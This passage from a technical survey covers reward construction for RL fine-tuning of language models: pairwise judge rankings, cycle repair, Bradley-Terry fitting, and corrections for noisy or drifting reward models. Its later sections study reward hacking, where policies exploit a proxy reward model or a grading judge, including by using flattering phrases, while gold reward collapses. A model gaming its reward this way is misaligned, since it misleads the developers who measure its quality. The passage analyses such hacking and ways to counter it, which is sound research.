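Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), published in August 2026, applies the idea to text. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same 40,500 human preferences. The judge ranked pairs much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of its lead disappeared when its verdicts were converted into scores for reinforcement learning. When both scorers had 3 billion parameters, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.5% with the scalar model and 31.4% with the judge. The judge had a slight advantage in this comparison because it also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

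The scores in that experiment were the judge's probabilities of preferring each response to a reference response. Wang and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes these probabilities less informative, because by its end the critique has already determined the verdict. In a related judge that rates single responses, they found that only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, which makes it hard to distinguish responses of similar quality.

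They set two requirements for a better reward. It should preserve order, so that a preferred response always gets the higher reward, and it should reflect margins, so that the gap between two rewards is proportional to the gap in quality. The proposed reward for a group works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses, with random placement as "Response A" or "Response B".
2. In the more expensive version, it judges each pair eight times, and the majority decides.
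3. If the verdicts contradict each other, an algorithm repairs them to form a single order.
4. Each response's reward is 0.1 times the number of responses that it beats.

A second version compares each response with anchors, which are stored responses from a fixed reference policy, instead of with the other members of the group. The reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors the response beats. The main experiments used eight responses per prompt and eight anchors.

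The factor of 0.1 would cancel in GRPO if the win count were the whole reward. However, policies that reason before answering also earn 1 for correct formatting. With eight responses, the scaled win count adds at most 0.7, so a well-formatted response always outscores a badly formatted one. Wang and colleagues found that results worsened when the factor exceeded 1, which they attribute to amplified noise. A likelier cause is that the scaled win count then outweighs the formatting reward.

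The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering, trained with scorers of the same size.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Judge's probability, no written reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | not reported |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
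| Wins within the group, eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The paper's main gains, from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, are the differences between the best result and the better of the two probability baselines on each benchmark. The extra judge calls explain only part of the improvement. In a test with the smaller scorers, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as RRC, and it reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for win counts within the group.

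### Whether win counts reflect margins

Win counts meet the first requirement when the verdicts are consistent, but they do not meet the second. Suppose the judge decides every pair and the verdicts contain no contradictions. The best of G responses then beats G − 1 others, the next beats G − 2, and so on down to zero, so the counts are evenly spaced whatever the qualities are. Responses with true qualities of 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the same as responses with qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

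When the comparisons in a group are consistent, the reward gap between two responses depends only on how many others rank between them. Wang and colleagues argue instead that a much better response defeats more competitors and so earns a larger gap. Win counts can be unevenly spaced only if the comparisons contain contradictions or ties, and RRC's published algorithm removes both by converting the verdicts into a complete order before it assigns rewards. Its advantages therefore match those of GOPO, which uses only ranks, except in overall size.

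Rewards can preserve the margins between responses if the judge is uncertain and the rewards reflect that uncertainty. Suppose the judge prefers one response to another with the Bradley-Terry probability for their qualities. For qualities of 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the average shares of votes won are 1.00, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.73, −0.49, −0.58 and −0.66, close to those from the true qualities. A majority vote discards this information because it counts a 5–3 win the same as an 8–0 win. Using more votes for each majority makes the order more reliable but pushes the rewards towards even spacing.

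Anchors can also preserve margins. If four anchors have qualities of 1.05, 3, 5 and 7, the same four responses beat 4, 1, 1 and 0 of them, which keeps the large gap below the best response. But anchors can't distinguish two responses with no anchor between them, so B and C tie.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of how much the margins between win rates add to their order. It compares training on win rates, with each tie counted as half a win, with training on their order alone. Win rates gave a slightly higher average over four benchmarks for both policies tested (61.79 against 61.49, and 48.04 against 47.67), but such small differences between single runs do not show that margins matter.

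### Equal responses and forced choices

A judge that must always name a winner creates differences even where none exist. Suppose four responses are equally good and the judge decides each of the six pairs by a coin toss. The wins can't come out equal, because six wins don't divide evenly among four responses. GRPO therefore always produces advantages of ordinary size:

| Wins | Probability | Advantages |
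|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 37.5% | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 37.5% | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12.5% | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 12.5% | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The same is true of every group with an even number of responses, including groups of eight and 16. Independent scores at least allow equally good responses to tie. With forced choices, equally good responses in these groups always push the policy in some direction, and if the judge breaks ties by a habit such as preferring the longer response, that direction is the same each time.

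Letting the judge declare a tie, worth half a win to each response, solves the simplest case, because four tied responses all have a win rate of 0.5 and zero advantage. But if the judge misses even one tie, preferring A to B while calling the other five pairs ties, A's advantage is 1.41 and B's is −1.41. In groups of eight equal responses, a judge that correctly recognises a tie 90% of the time, independently for each pair, finds all 28 pairs tied in only about 5% of groups.

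Subtracting the mean win rate without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, limits the effect of a wrong verdict. In the group with a single wrong verdict, A and B would get advantages of 0.17 and −0.17, compared with 0.50 and −0.50 for the best and worst responses in a clearly ordered group. Win rates suit this approach better than raw scores because they always lie between 0 and 1, which rules out extreme outliers.

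### Repairing a cycle

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a group of three, each response has one win and one loss, so every advantage is zero. If the group also contains D, which loses to all three, the wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0 and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The update makes D less likely but contains no information about how A, B and C rank against each other.

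RRC repairs such cycles with the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that agrees with the most votes. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 7–1, B to C by 6–2, and C to A by 5–3. The six possible orders agree with these numbers of votes:

| Order | Votes in agreement, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 |
| C, A, B | 5 + 7 + 2 = 14 |
| B, C, A | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 |
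| A, C, B | 3 + 2 + 7 = 12 |
| B, A, C | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 |

The rule picks the order A, B, C, which overturns the weakest majority. Checking every order is impractical for large groups, since eight responses have 40,320 orders. RRC therefore locks in the preference for the most one-sided pair first, then the next, and discards any preference that would complete a cycle. With D last, the repaired advantages for A, B, C and D are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update now suppresses C instead of reinforcing it.

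The repair is an improvement if A is better than C. The 5–3 vote is weak evidence either way, because a judge with no preference would split eight votes at least that unevenly 73% of the time. If all three responses are equally good, the repair replaces an accurate tie with a false order. With only one vote per pair, the rule has no basis for choosing, because the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each agree with two of the three verdicts.

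Removing the repair lowered RRC's AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 points with the larger one.

### Cycles as random errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, treat cycles as evidence of random mistakes by the judge. They tested judges on groups of four responses from RewardBench 2 and found cycles in 5.0% of groups with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Picking the winner of each comparison at random would produce cycles in 62.5%. The rate is likely to be higher in GRPO, where responses are often closer in quality. There are also more sets of three that could form a cycle in a larger GRPO group, with 56 in a group of eight compared with four in a group of four.

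Larger groups also make it easier to identify the mistake. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E and the judge's only error is to prefer E to B. That verdict forms one three-way cycle with C and another with D, while each correct verdict in these cycles appears in only one. Counting wins gives A through E scores of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so B ties with C, and D with E. Removing the wrong verdict and subtracting each response's losses from its wins gives 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which restores the true order.

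The method, Topological Consensus Rewards, looks for an order that contradicts as few verdicts as possible. It places any response with no remaining losses at the front and any response with no remaining wins at the back. When neither exists, it moves the response with the most wins minus losses to the front. It then deletes the verdicts that contradict the order and computes wins minus losses from the rest. In a cycle of three, each response has one win and one loss, so the choice of which to put first is arbitrary.

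Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter policy five times with each reward and tested it on Arena-Hard 2.0, where the starting policy scored 49.1. After training, the average score was 48.4 with independent scores, 49.4 with joint ranking, 51.6 with plain win rates and 52.9 with filtered comparisons. Switching from independent scores to plain win rates therefore raised the average more than filtering the comparisons did. HodgeRank, an older method that fits scores to comparisons by least squares, reached 52.5. The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so filtering's lead over plain win rates is only about twice its standard error, and its lead over HodgeRank could easily be chance.

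The share of groups with cycles is a diagnostic that needs no human labels, but it does not measure accuracy. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle. Liu and colleagues also found that prompts that made the judge more decisive raised both its accuracy and its cycle rate. One prompt gave 85.7% accuracy and cycles in 6.7% of groups, while a more cautious one gave 76.8% and 2.3% because the judge declared more ties.

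### Cycles as disagreement between criteria

A cycle can also occur when every individual judgment is right. Suppose three responses rank A, B, C on helpfulness, B, C, A on accuracy, and C, A, B on safety. A judge that prefers whichever response wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Repeated votes can't remove the cycle because the judge will make the same choices every time, and deleting a verdict discards a correct judgment.

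Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, build on a preference model that can represent such cycles. The model places each response as a point in several two-dimensional planes. Within one plane, the strength of a preference depends on the angle between two responses. If θ is a response's angle and both points lie at distance 1 from the centre, the score of response i against response j is

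s(i, j) = sin(θ_i − θ_j)

Among three responses at 240, 120 and 0 degrees, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by 0.87. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a cycle.

The training method, GPRL, averages each response's scores against the other responses in the group, separately for each plane. It standardises these averages within each plane, then sums them with weights that the preference model derives from the prompt. This weighted sum replaces GRPO's advantage. Umer and colleagues used three planes, which they describe as roughly capturing trade-offs such as factual accuracy against fluency.

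The table applies the same arithmetic to the three-criterion example, as if each plane corresponded to one criterion.

| Response | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Safety | Sum with equal weights | Sum with helpfulness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| B | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

With equal weights, the three responses tie, as they do when the training code counts wins. If the prompt calls for more weight on helpfulness, the update reinforces A and suppresses C. This order comes from a stated priority rather than from which verdict an algorithm deleted. A cycle within a single plane still averages to zero, so GPRL can act on disagreement between planes but not within one.

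Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for response length, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preferences. Without the correction, the win rates were closer, at 48.3% and 40.5%. The preference model alone does not explain the gain, because using it in place of the Bradley-Terry model lowered the length-corrected result in two older methods that train on repeated batches of preferences. GPRL also adjusts the weights and tightens the KL penalty when one plane begins to dominate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of representing cycles.

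A developer can test whether a cycle comes from random errors or from disagreement between criteria by having the judge repeat the comparisons in it. Random errors should disappear or move to other pairs, while disagreement between criteria should persist. The developer can also ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. If disagreement between criteria caused the cycle, each criterion should give a consistent order on its own.

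### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to one group

A training run can also fit Bradley-Terry scores directly to the verdicts on one group. This needs no separate reward model, since the scores describe only those responses and the training code discards them afterwards. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do this for agents that repair software. Tests decide whether each attempt passes or fails, and the policy itself compares attempts that had the same outcome. It names the better one and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong, with a weight m of 1, 2 or 3. The fitted scores s minimise

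−Σ m · log σ(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) · Σ s²

The first sum runs over comparisons and the second over attempts. Without the second sum, an attempt that won every comparison would have an infinite score.

If the judge compares every pair once and all preferences have equal weight, the fitted scores rank the attempts in the same order as their win counts, including ties, and only the spacing between scores changes. Liu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this: a closely related fit scored 51.5 on Arena-Hard, and plain win rates scored 51.6. Fitting is more useful when the judge has compared only some of the pairs, because a win over a strong opponent then raises the score more than a win over a weak one.

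Wu and colleagues use a Swiss-style schedule, as in chess tournaments. Each round pairs attempts with similar numbers of wins, preferably ones that have not yet been compared. With eight attempts, five rounds of four comparisons make 20 in total, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

The code then standardises the fitted scores and sets those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero. This dead zone keeps small differences near the middle from affecting the reward. Some differences still get through when all the attempts are equally good, because standardising has already stretched their scores to the usual spread. The code compresses and centres the remaining scores and limits them to between −0.15 and 0.15. It adds them to the test result of 0 or 1, so a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one.

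The main experiments applied this adjustment only to failed attempts. It raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 31.0% to 33.2% for a 14-billion-parameter policy and from 34.4% to 35.5% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Random adjustments of the same size left the smaller policy at 30.9%, so the comparisons themselves mattered here, unlike in the mathematics experiment, where a random order produced most of the gain. The judge's prompt also included a correct solution, which the policy did not have while working.

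### The cost of comparing eight responses

Comparing every pair takes many judge calls in larger groups, since 16 responses form 120 pairs. The table lists the number of calls each scheme needs for a group of eight.

| Scheme | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Joint scoring of the whole group | 1 |
| Independent scoring | 8 |
| RankBuffer, average over a run | about 9 |
| Swiss-style schedule | 20 |
| Tournament-GRPO, three knockout tournaments | 21 |
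| Every pair once | 28 |
| ArenaRL, 14 matches judged in both orders | 28 |
| Seven or eight anchors | 56 or 64 |
| Every pair, eight votes | 224 |

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce comparisons, but for a group of eight responses, anchors do this only if there are three or fewer. The anchor version of RRC nevertheless trained faster than the version that compares responses within the group, possibly because the judge can compare each response with stored anchors as soon as the policy generates it.

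*RankBuffer* (2026) describes implementations of the two tournament methods. Tournament-GRPO shuffles the eight responses into a knockout bracket three times and adds up the results. Each bracket takes seven matches and leaves four responses without a win. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best response fails to reach the final in 43% of random brackets because it meets the best one earlier. ArenaRL reduces this problem by first comparing one response with each of the other seven and using the results to seed the bracket. Both methods must run their rounds in sequence, which slows training.

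RankBuffer's own method saves work by storing responses that the judge has already ranked. Initially, four stored responses for each prompt, ordered from worst to best, divide the scale into five intervals. The judge compares each new response with the stored ones and places it in an interval, independently of the rest of the group. Only responses that land in the same interval need a further call, in which the judge ranks them together. Rewards are then evenly spaced from −1 to 1 according to the final order.

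The stored set changes as the policy improves. A response that beats all the stored ones can become the new upper end, and a crowded interval gains a dividing point. The code removes interior responses whose neighbouring intervals have stayed empty for three passes through the data. The average set grew from 4 to 7.5 responses over four passes. Since the savings depend on reusing judgments, the method needs prompts that recur during training.

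The number of calls doesn't fully measure the computation required, because each placement requires the judge to read several stored responses. RankBuffer made only 17% more calls than independent scoring but used 3.5 times as many judge tokens over the run (89 million versus 25 million). Comparing every pair used 201 million.

### Head-to-head results

*RankBuffer* and *MatrixReward* each compare many of these rewards, keeping the policy, judge and number of steps the same within the study. Each used eight responses per prompt and four benchmarks of open-ended requests. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column because the two studies used different prompts and judges.

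| Reward or method | RankBuffer study, Qwen3-8B | MatrixReward study, Qwen3-8B | MatrixReward study, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores, GRPO | 53.06 | 54.77 | 38.28 |
| Independent scores, Dr. GRPO | 45.60 | 52.87 | 35.72 |
| Independent scores, GOPO | – | 53.53 | 34.85 |
| Independent scores, DAPO | 53.44 | 56.09 | 39.93 |
| RRC, wins against anchors | 51.61 | – | – |
| RRC, wins within the group | 57.71 | 61.79 | 48.04 |
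| All pairs, order only | 56.38 | 61.49 | 47.67 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.82 | 57.82 | 46.58 |
| ArenaRL | 57.47 | 58.62 | 47.04 |
| RankBuffer | 57.27 | – | – |
| MatrixReward | – | 63.02 | 49.84 |

In both studies, the model that supplied the rewards also graded the benchmarks, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's preferences would look better than it was. Methods whose rewards capture those preferences more precisely would benefit most. RRC's own evaluation used GPT models as graders, so it is less exposed to this problem, and it also favoured comparisons. Neither head-to-head study reports repeated training runs, so gaps of a point or less between methods are weak evidence.

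Within these limits, comparing responses in the same group beat scoring them independently in every case. GOPO did worse than ordinary GRPO with both policies, by 1.2 and 3.4 points. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks, because GOPO used the sum of separate scores for several criteria while GRPO used one overall score. The row for all pairs is more informative because that method also keeps only the order of the responses, but takes it from direct comparisons. It finished eight points above GOPO with one policy and almost 13 above with the other. Using ranks did little when the judge scored each response alone, and the larger gain came from asking the judge to compare responses.

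The anchor version of RRC did best in RRC's own experiments but scored below ordinary GRPO in the RankBuffer study. RRC sampled its anchors from a reference policy, while the RankBuffer study used seven responses per prompt from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers. If the policy soon beat all seven, its responses to that prompt would tie and have zero advantage. RankBuffer's records suggest that this happened often. By the end of training, responses that had extended the scale upward made up 82% of the top tenth of the stored set. Freezing that set after the first pass lowered RankBuffer's average score from 57.27 to 55.01.

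Wang and colleagues prefer fixed anchors because anchors from the current policy would grow stronger and make the rewards drift. GRPO removes any drift that affects a whole group equally, so in long runs, fixed anchors that have become too weak relative to the policy may be a bigger problem than drift. A warning sign is a rising share of groups in which every response beats every anchor.

MatrixReward had the highest averages in its study. The judge compares every pair separately on three to five criteria written for the prompt, and each response gets a win rate for each criterion. The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses and less to criteria that duplicate each other, then combines these weights with preset ones. For each response it measures the distance D⁺ to a profile made of the best result on every criterion and the distance D⁻ to a profile made of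 the worst. The reward is

D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

In one group of eight poems, the best poem was 0.013 from the ideal profile and 0.232 from the worst profile, which gave it a reward of 0.95.

Separate criteria did not help by themselves. When Shen and colleagues replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, the score fell from 63.02 to 59.83, below the 61.79 for a single overall verdict per pair. The full method also needed 112 calls per group and 2.0 billion judge tokens over the run. Asking for the verdicts on all criteria in one call cut the tokens by 74%. This version averaged 62.23, only 0.44 points above RRC's win counts, which required about as many tokens.

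## Discounting unreliable scores and watching the run

A reward model can rank the starting policy's responses well and still rank responses poorly later in the run. Each update moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, which can include some unlike any in the reward model's training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training responses and on the optimised policy's responses.

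### How ranking accuracy falls during a run

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures how disagreement between a proxy reward model and a larger gold reward model grows during policy training. The starting policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained the proxy on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained the policy against the proxy with Dr. GRPO. Every 50 steps, they sampled new pairs of responses from the policy and checked how often the two reward models preferred the same one.

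One policy, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, learned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. As its KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing. Over the run, the share of responses with the wrong advantage sign grew, and the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then collapsed. The gold model had also labelled the proxy's training data, so a difference in standards between the two models can't explain the decline. A proxy with 2.8 billion parameters started with similar accuracy but lost it more slowly.

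Pass/fail scorers can become less accurate too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers and finds that almost every published error rate was measured on a fixed set of outputs. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### How close an advantage is to changing sign

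SignCert-PO, the method proposed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keeps the reward model fixed and gives less weight to responses whose advantage sign appears fragile. It measures fragility by how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign.

The last layer computes a score w·h + b from a response's representation h. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels b, so the advantage of response j is

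A_j = w·(h_j − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average representation. If w changes by a vector δ, the advantage changes by δ·(h_j − h̄). For a given length of δ, the effect is largest when δ points directly along h_j − h̄ or directly against it, and then equals the length of δ times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

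The researchers call this the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small when the advantage is close to zero or when the response's representation is far from the group's average. It also equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h_j − h̄. A small radius therefore means most of what sets the response apart from its group lies in directions that don't affect the score.

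SignCert-PO assumes that the last layer could be wrong by any vector of length up to ε, and replaces each advantage with its worst case:

ρ_j·A_j, where ρ_j = 1 − ε/Δ_j

This moves the advantage towards zero by ε‖h_j − h̄‖, and past zero if the radius is smaller than ε. The worst case is calculated separately for each response, so the assumed error in the same layer can differ between responses.

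Suppose the representation has two coordinates and w = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the score. The table uses ε = 0.5 and the earlier scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Response | Advantage | Second coordinate, relative to the mean | Distance from the mean | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 0.38 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
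| C | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| D | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.65 |

A has the highest score but loses five sixths of its advantage, because it differs from the others mainly in a direction that does not affect the score. B and C start with advantages of equal size, but C keeps half of its advantage and B's changes sign. The new advantages add up to −0.80 instead of zero. SignCert-PO does not correct this, so the update tends to move probability from the sampled responses to others that the policy could have written.

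The calculation shows only that a slightly different last layer would have put B below average, not that B really is below average. The method also reverses many advantages by design. It sets ε in each batch to a chosen quantile of the radii, and the best quantile for the Pythia policy was 0.4, which reverses about 40% of all advantages. Most of the reversed advantages are small to begin with.

### What the reweighting achieved

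The researchers compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO and three other defences:

- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) averages the scores of an ensemble of three smaller reward models and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement.
- BSPO comes from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). It predicts which tokens the original policy might have produced and discourages the new policy from choosing tokens outside that range.
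- AdvPO comes from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). It estimates each score's uncertainty from the last layer's representations and trains on a pessimistic reward. Its estimates tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards better than ensembles of similar total size, but they require the reward model's training data.

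Each method trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies with eight responses per prompt, on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The gold scorer was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for the two smallest policies on TL;DR and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows how often the gold scorer preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
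|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helped most where Dr. GRPO did badly. On Pythia 1B, it raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%, and two other judges ranked the methods they compared in the same order. On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than they started, while SignCert-PO improved them. But on TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr. GRPO, and BSPO beat both by 12 points. Several baseline results for the larger policies and for AlpacaFarm come from single runs.

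Much of the 39-point gain on Pythia 1B came from avoiding a late collapse. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. A developer who stopped the Dr. GRPO run at its peak would have kept most of the benefit, but finding that peak requires regular checks against a gold scorer.

A simpler version that ignored the distance between representations and used only the size of the advantage also captured most of the gain, with a win rate of 54.3%. It moves every advantage in a batch towards zero by the same amount, and a developer can try it without access to the reward model's internal representations.

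The best quantile differed between the two models. With a quantile of 0.1, SignCert-PO scored 20.3% on Pythia 1B, no better than Dr. GRPO. On Qwen 1.5B, 0.1 was the best setting, and the 0.4 that suited Pythia lowered the win rate to 60.1%. The researchers chose every method's settings by the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a trustworthy gold score could not do.

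SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty's coefficient β was 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the reweighting. But Umer and colleagues point out that KL penalties and early stopping limit the available gain without distinguishing real improvement from reward hacking. In an example from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the policy's tendency to hack. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards its starting behaviour and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

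The radius measures how sensitive a score is, not whether it is correct. If the reward model's representation of a flattering phrase points directly along w, a response with that phrase gets a large radius and keeps most of its undeserved advantage. The test changes only the last layer, so it cannot detect errors in the representations. If every response in the group contains the phrase, its shared effect cancels from both A_j and h_j − h̄. The update then does not discourage the phrase, and the radius does not reveal the problem.

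Retraining the reward model during the run addresses the drift more directly. In a single run on Pythia 1B, the researchers retrained it every 100,000 samples with a method that adapts it to the policy's current responses. This raised Dr. GRPO's win rate to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%.

### Correcting a pass/fail reward with known error rates

When rewards are only pass or fail, a simple model shows how much random error the update can survive. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the scorer passes a wrong response and ρ⁻ the probability that it fails a correct one. A correct response then has an expected reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong one has an expected reward of ρ⁺. The difference is

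J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Let J be the pass rate for correct responses minus the pass rate for wrong ones, which is 1 with perfect scoring. Subtracting the mean reward removes the constant ρ⁺, the rate at which wrong responses pass, so random flips multiply every expected centred reward by J. If the scorer passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 30% of correct ones, the expected signal is half its normal size but still points the right way. The signal vanishes when the two error rates add up to one and reverses when their sum exceeds one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) confirmed the change of direction in *Rate or Fate?* by training a model with GRPO to write Python programs and flipping test results at different rates.

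Their theory predicts that a policy with J above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained with clean rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise lowers the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi explain that the two results are compatible because the second assumes a KL penalty. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the policy ends up closer to where it started.

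El Mansouri and colleagues restore the signal by replacing each observed reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If 20% of wrong responses pass and 30% of correct ones fail, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. Correct responses then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong responses average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which are their true rewards.

This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's standardisation would cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Without the correction, noise multiplies GRPO's expected gradient by the correlation between true and observed rewards, which equals J times the true standard deviation divided by the observed one. With the same error rates, this factor is 0.50 when half the responses are correct, 0.29 when one in sixteen is, and 0.26 when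 fifteen in sixteen are. Noise therefore weakens learning most on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or solves.

To use the correction, a developer needs to know both error rates, which must add up to less than one. The chance of an error must also depend only on whether the response is correct. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates on a fifth of the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They altered numbers in half of the correct solutions to produce wrong ones. With 747 correct and 747 wrong solutions, the estimate of J is within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. But the altered solutions may not resemble the policy's own mistakes, and the error rates can change during the run.

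The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B trained with Dr. GRPO and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, whose scores the researchers converted to pass or fail. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The estimated error rates were 2.0% and 39.2%, so the correction multiplied every advantage by 1.7. Because the researchers used the same rates for every prompt, the correction is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. A developer could try that without estimating error rates.

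The evidence for the GRPO version is weaker. In one experiment, the researchers corrected the rewards but kept the usual standardisation, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They took this as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary. But their analysis shows that standardisation cancels the correction, so the two runs used practically the same advantages, and the 3.7-point difference probably reflects chance. With two real reward models, the full correction improved GRPO by 2.7 and 2.8 points, which is less than that difference.

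*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticises such corrections for assuming that errors are independent and that their rates are accurately known. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when the wrong labels resembled the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

### Giving noisy groups less weight

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces S-GRPO, which assumes that each reward is flipped with probability p and chooses the group weight that brings GRPO's observed advantages closest to the true ones in mean squared error. The best weight is the correlation between observed and true rewards. S-GRPO multiplies the advantages by this correlation, which gives smaller updates from the groups where noise does the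 most damage. Noise-corrected GRPO effectively divides by it, which restores the average size of the update but amplifies the noise.

The weight depends on an estimate of the true success rate. If a share r̄ of the group passes, the estimate is

t = (r̄ − p) / (1 − 2p)

limited to between 0 and 1. For a group of eight with p = 0.1, the weight is 0.80 when four responses pass, 0.72 when two pass and 0.42 when one passes. With p = 0.15, a single pass is so likely to be an error that t falls to zero and the group has no effect on the policy. The same happens when seven of the eight pass.

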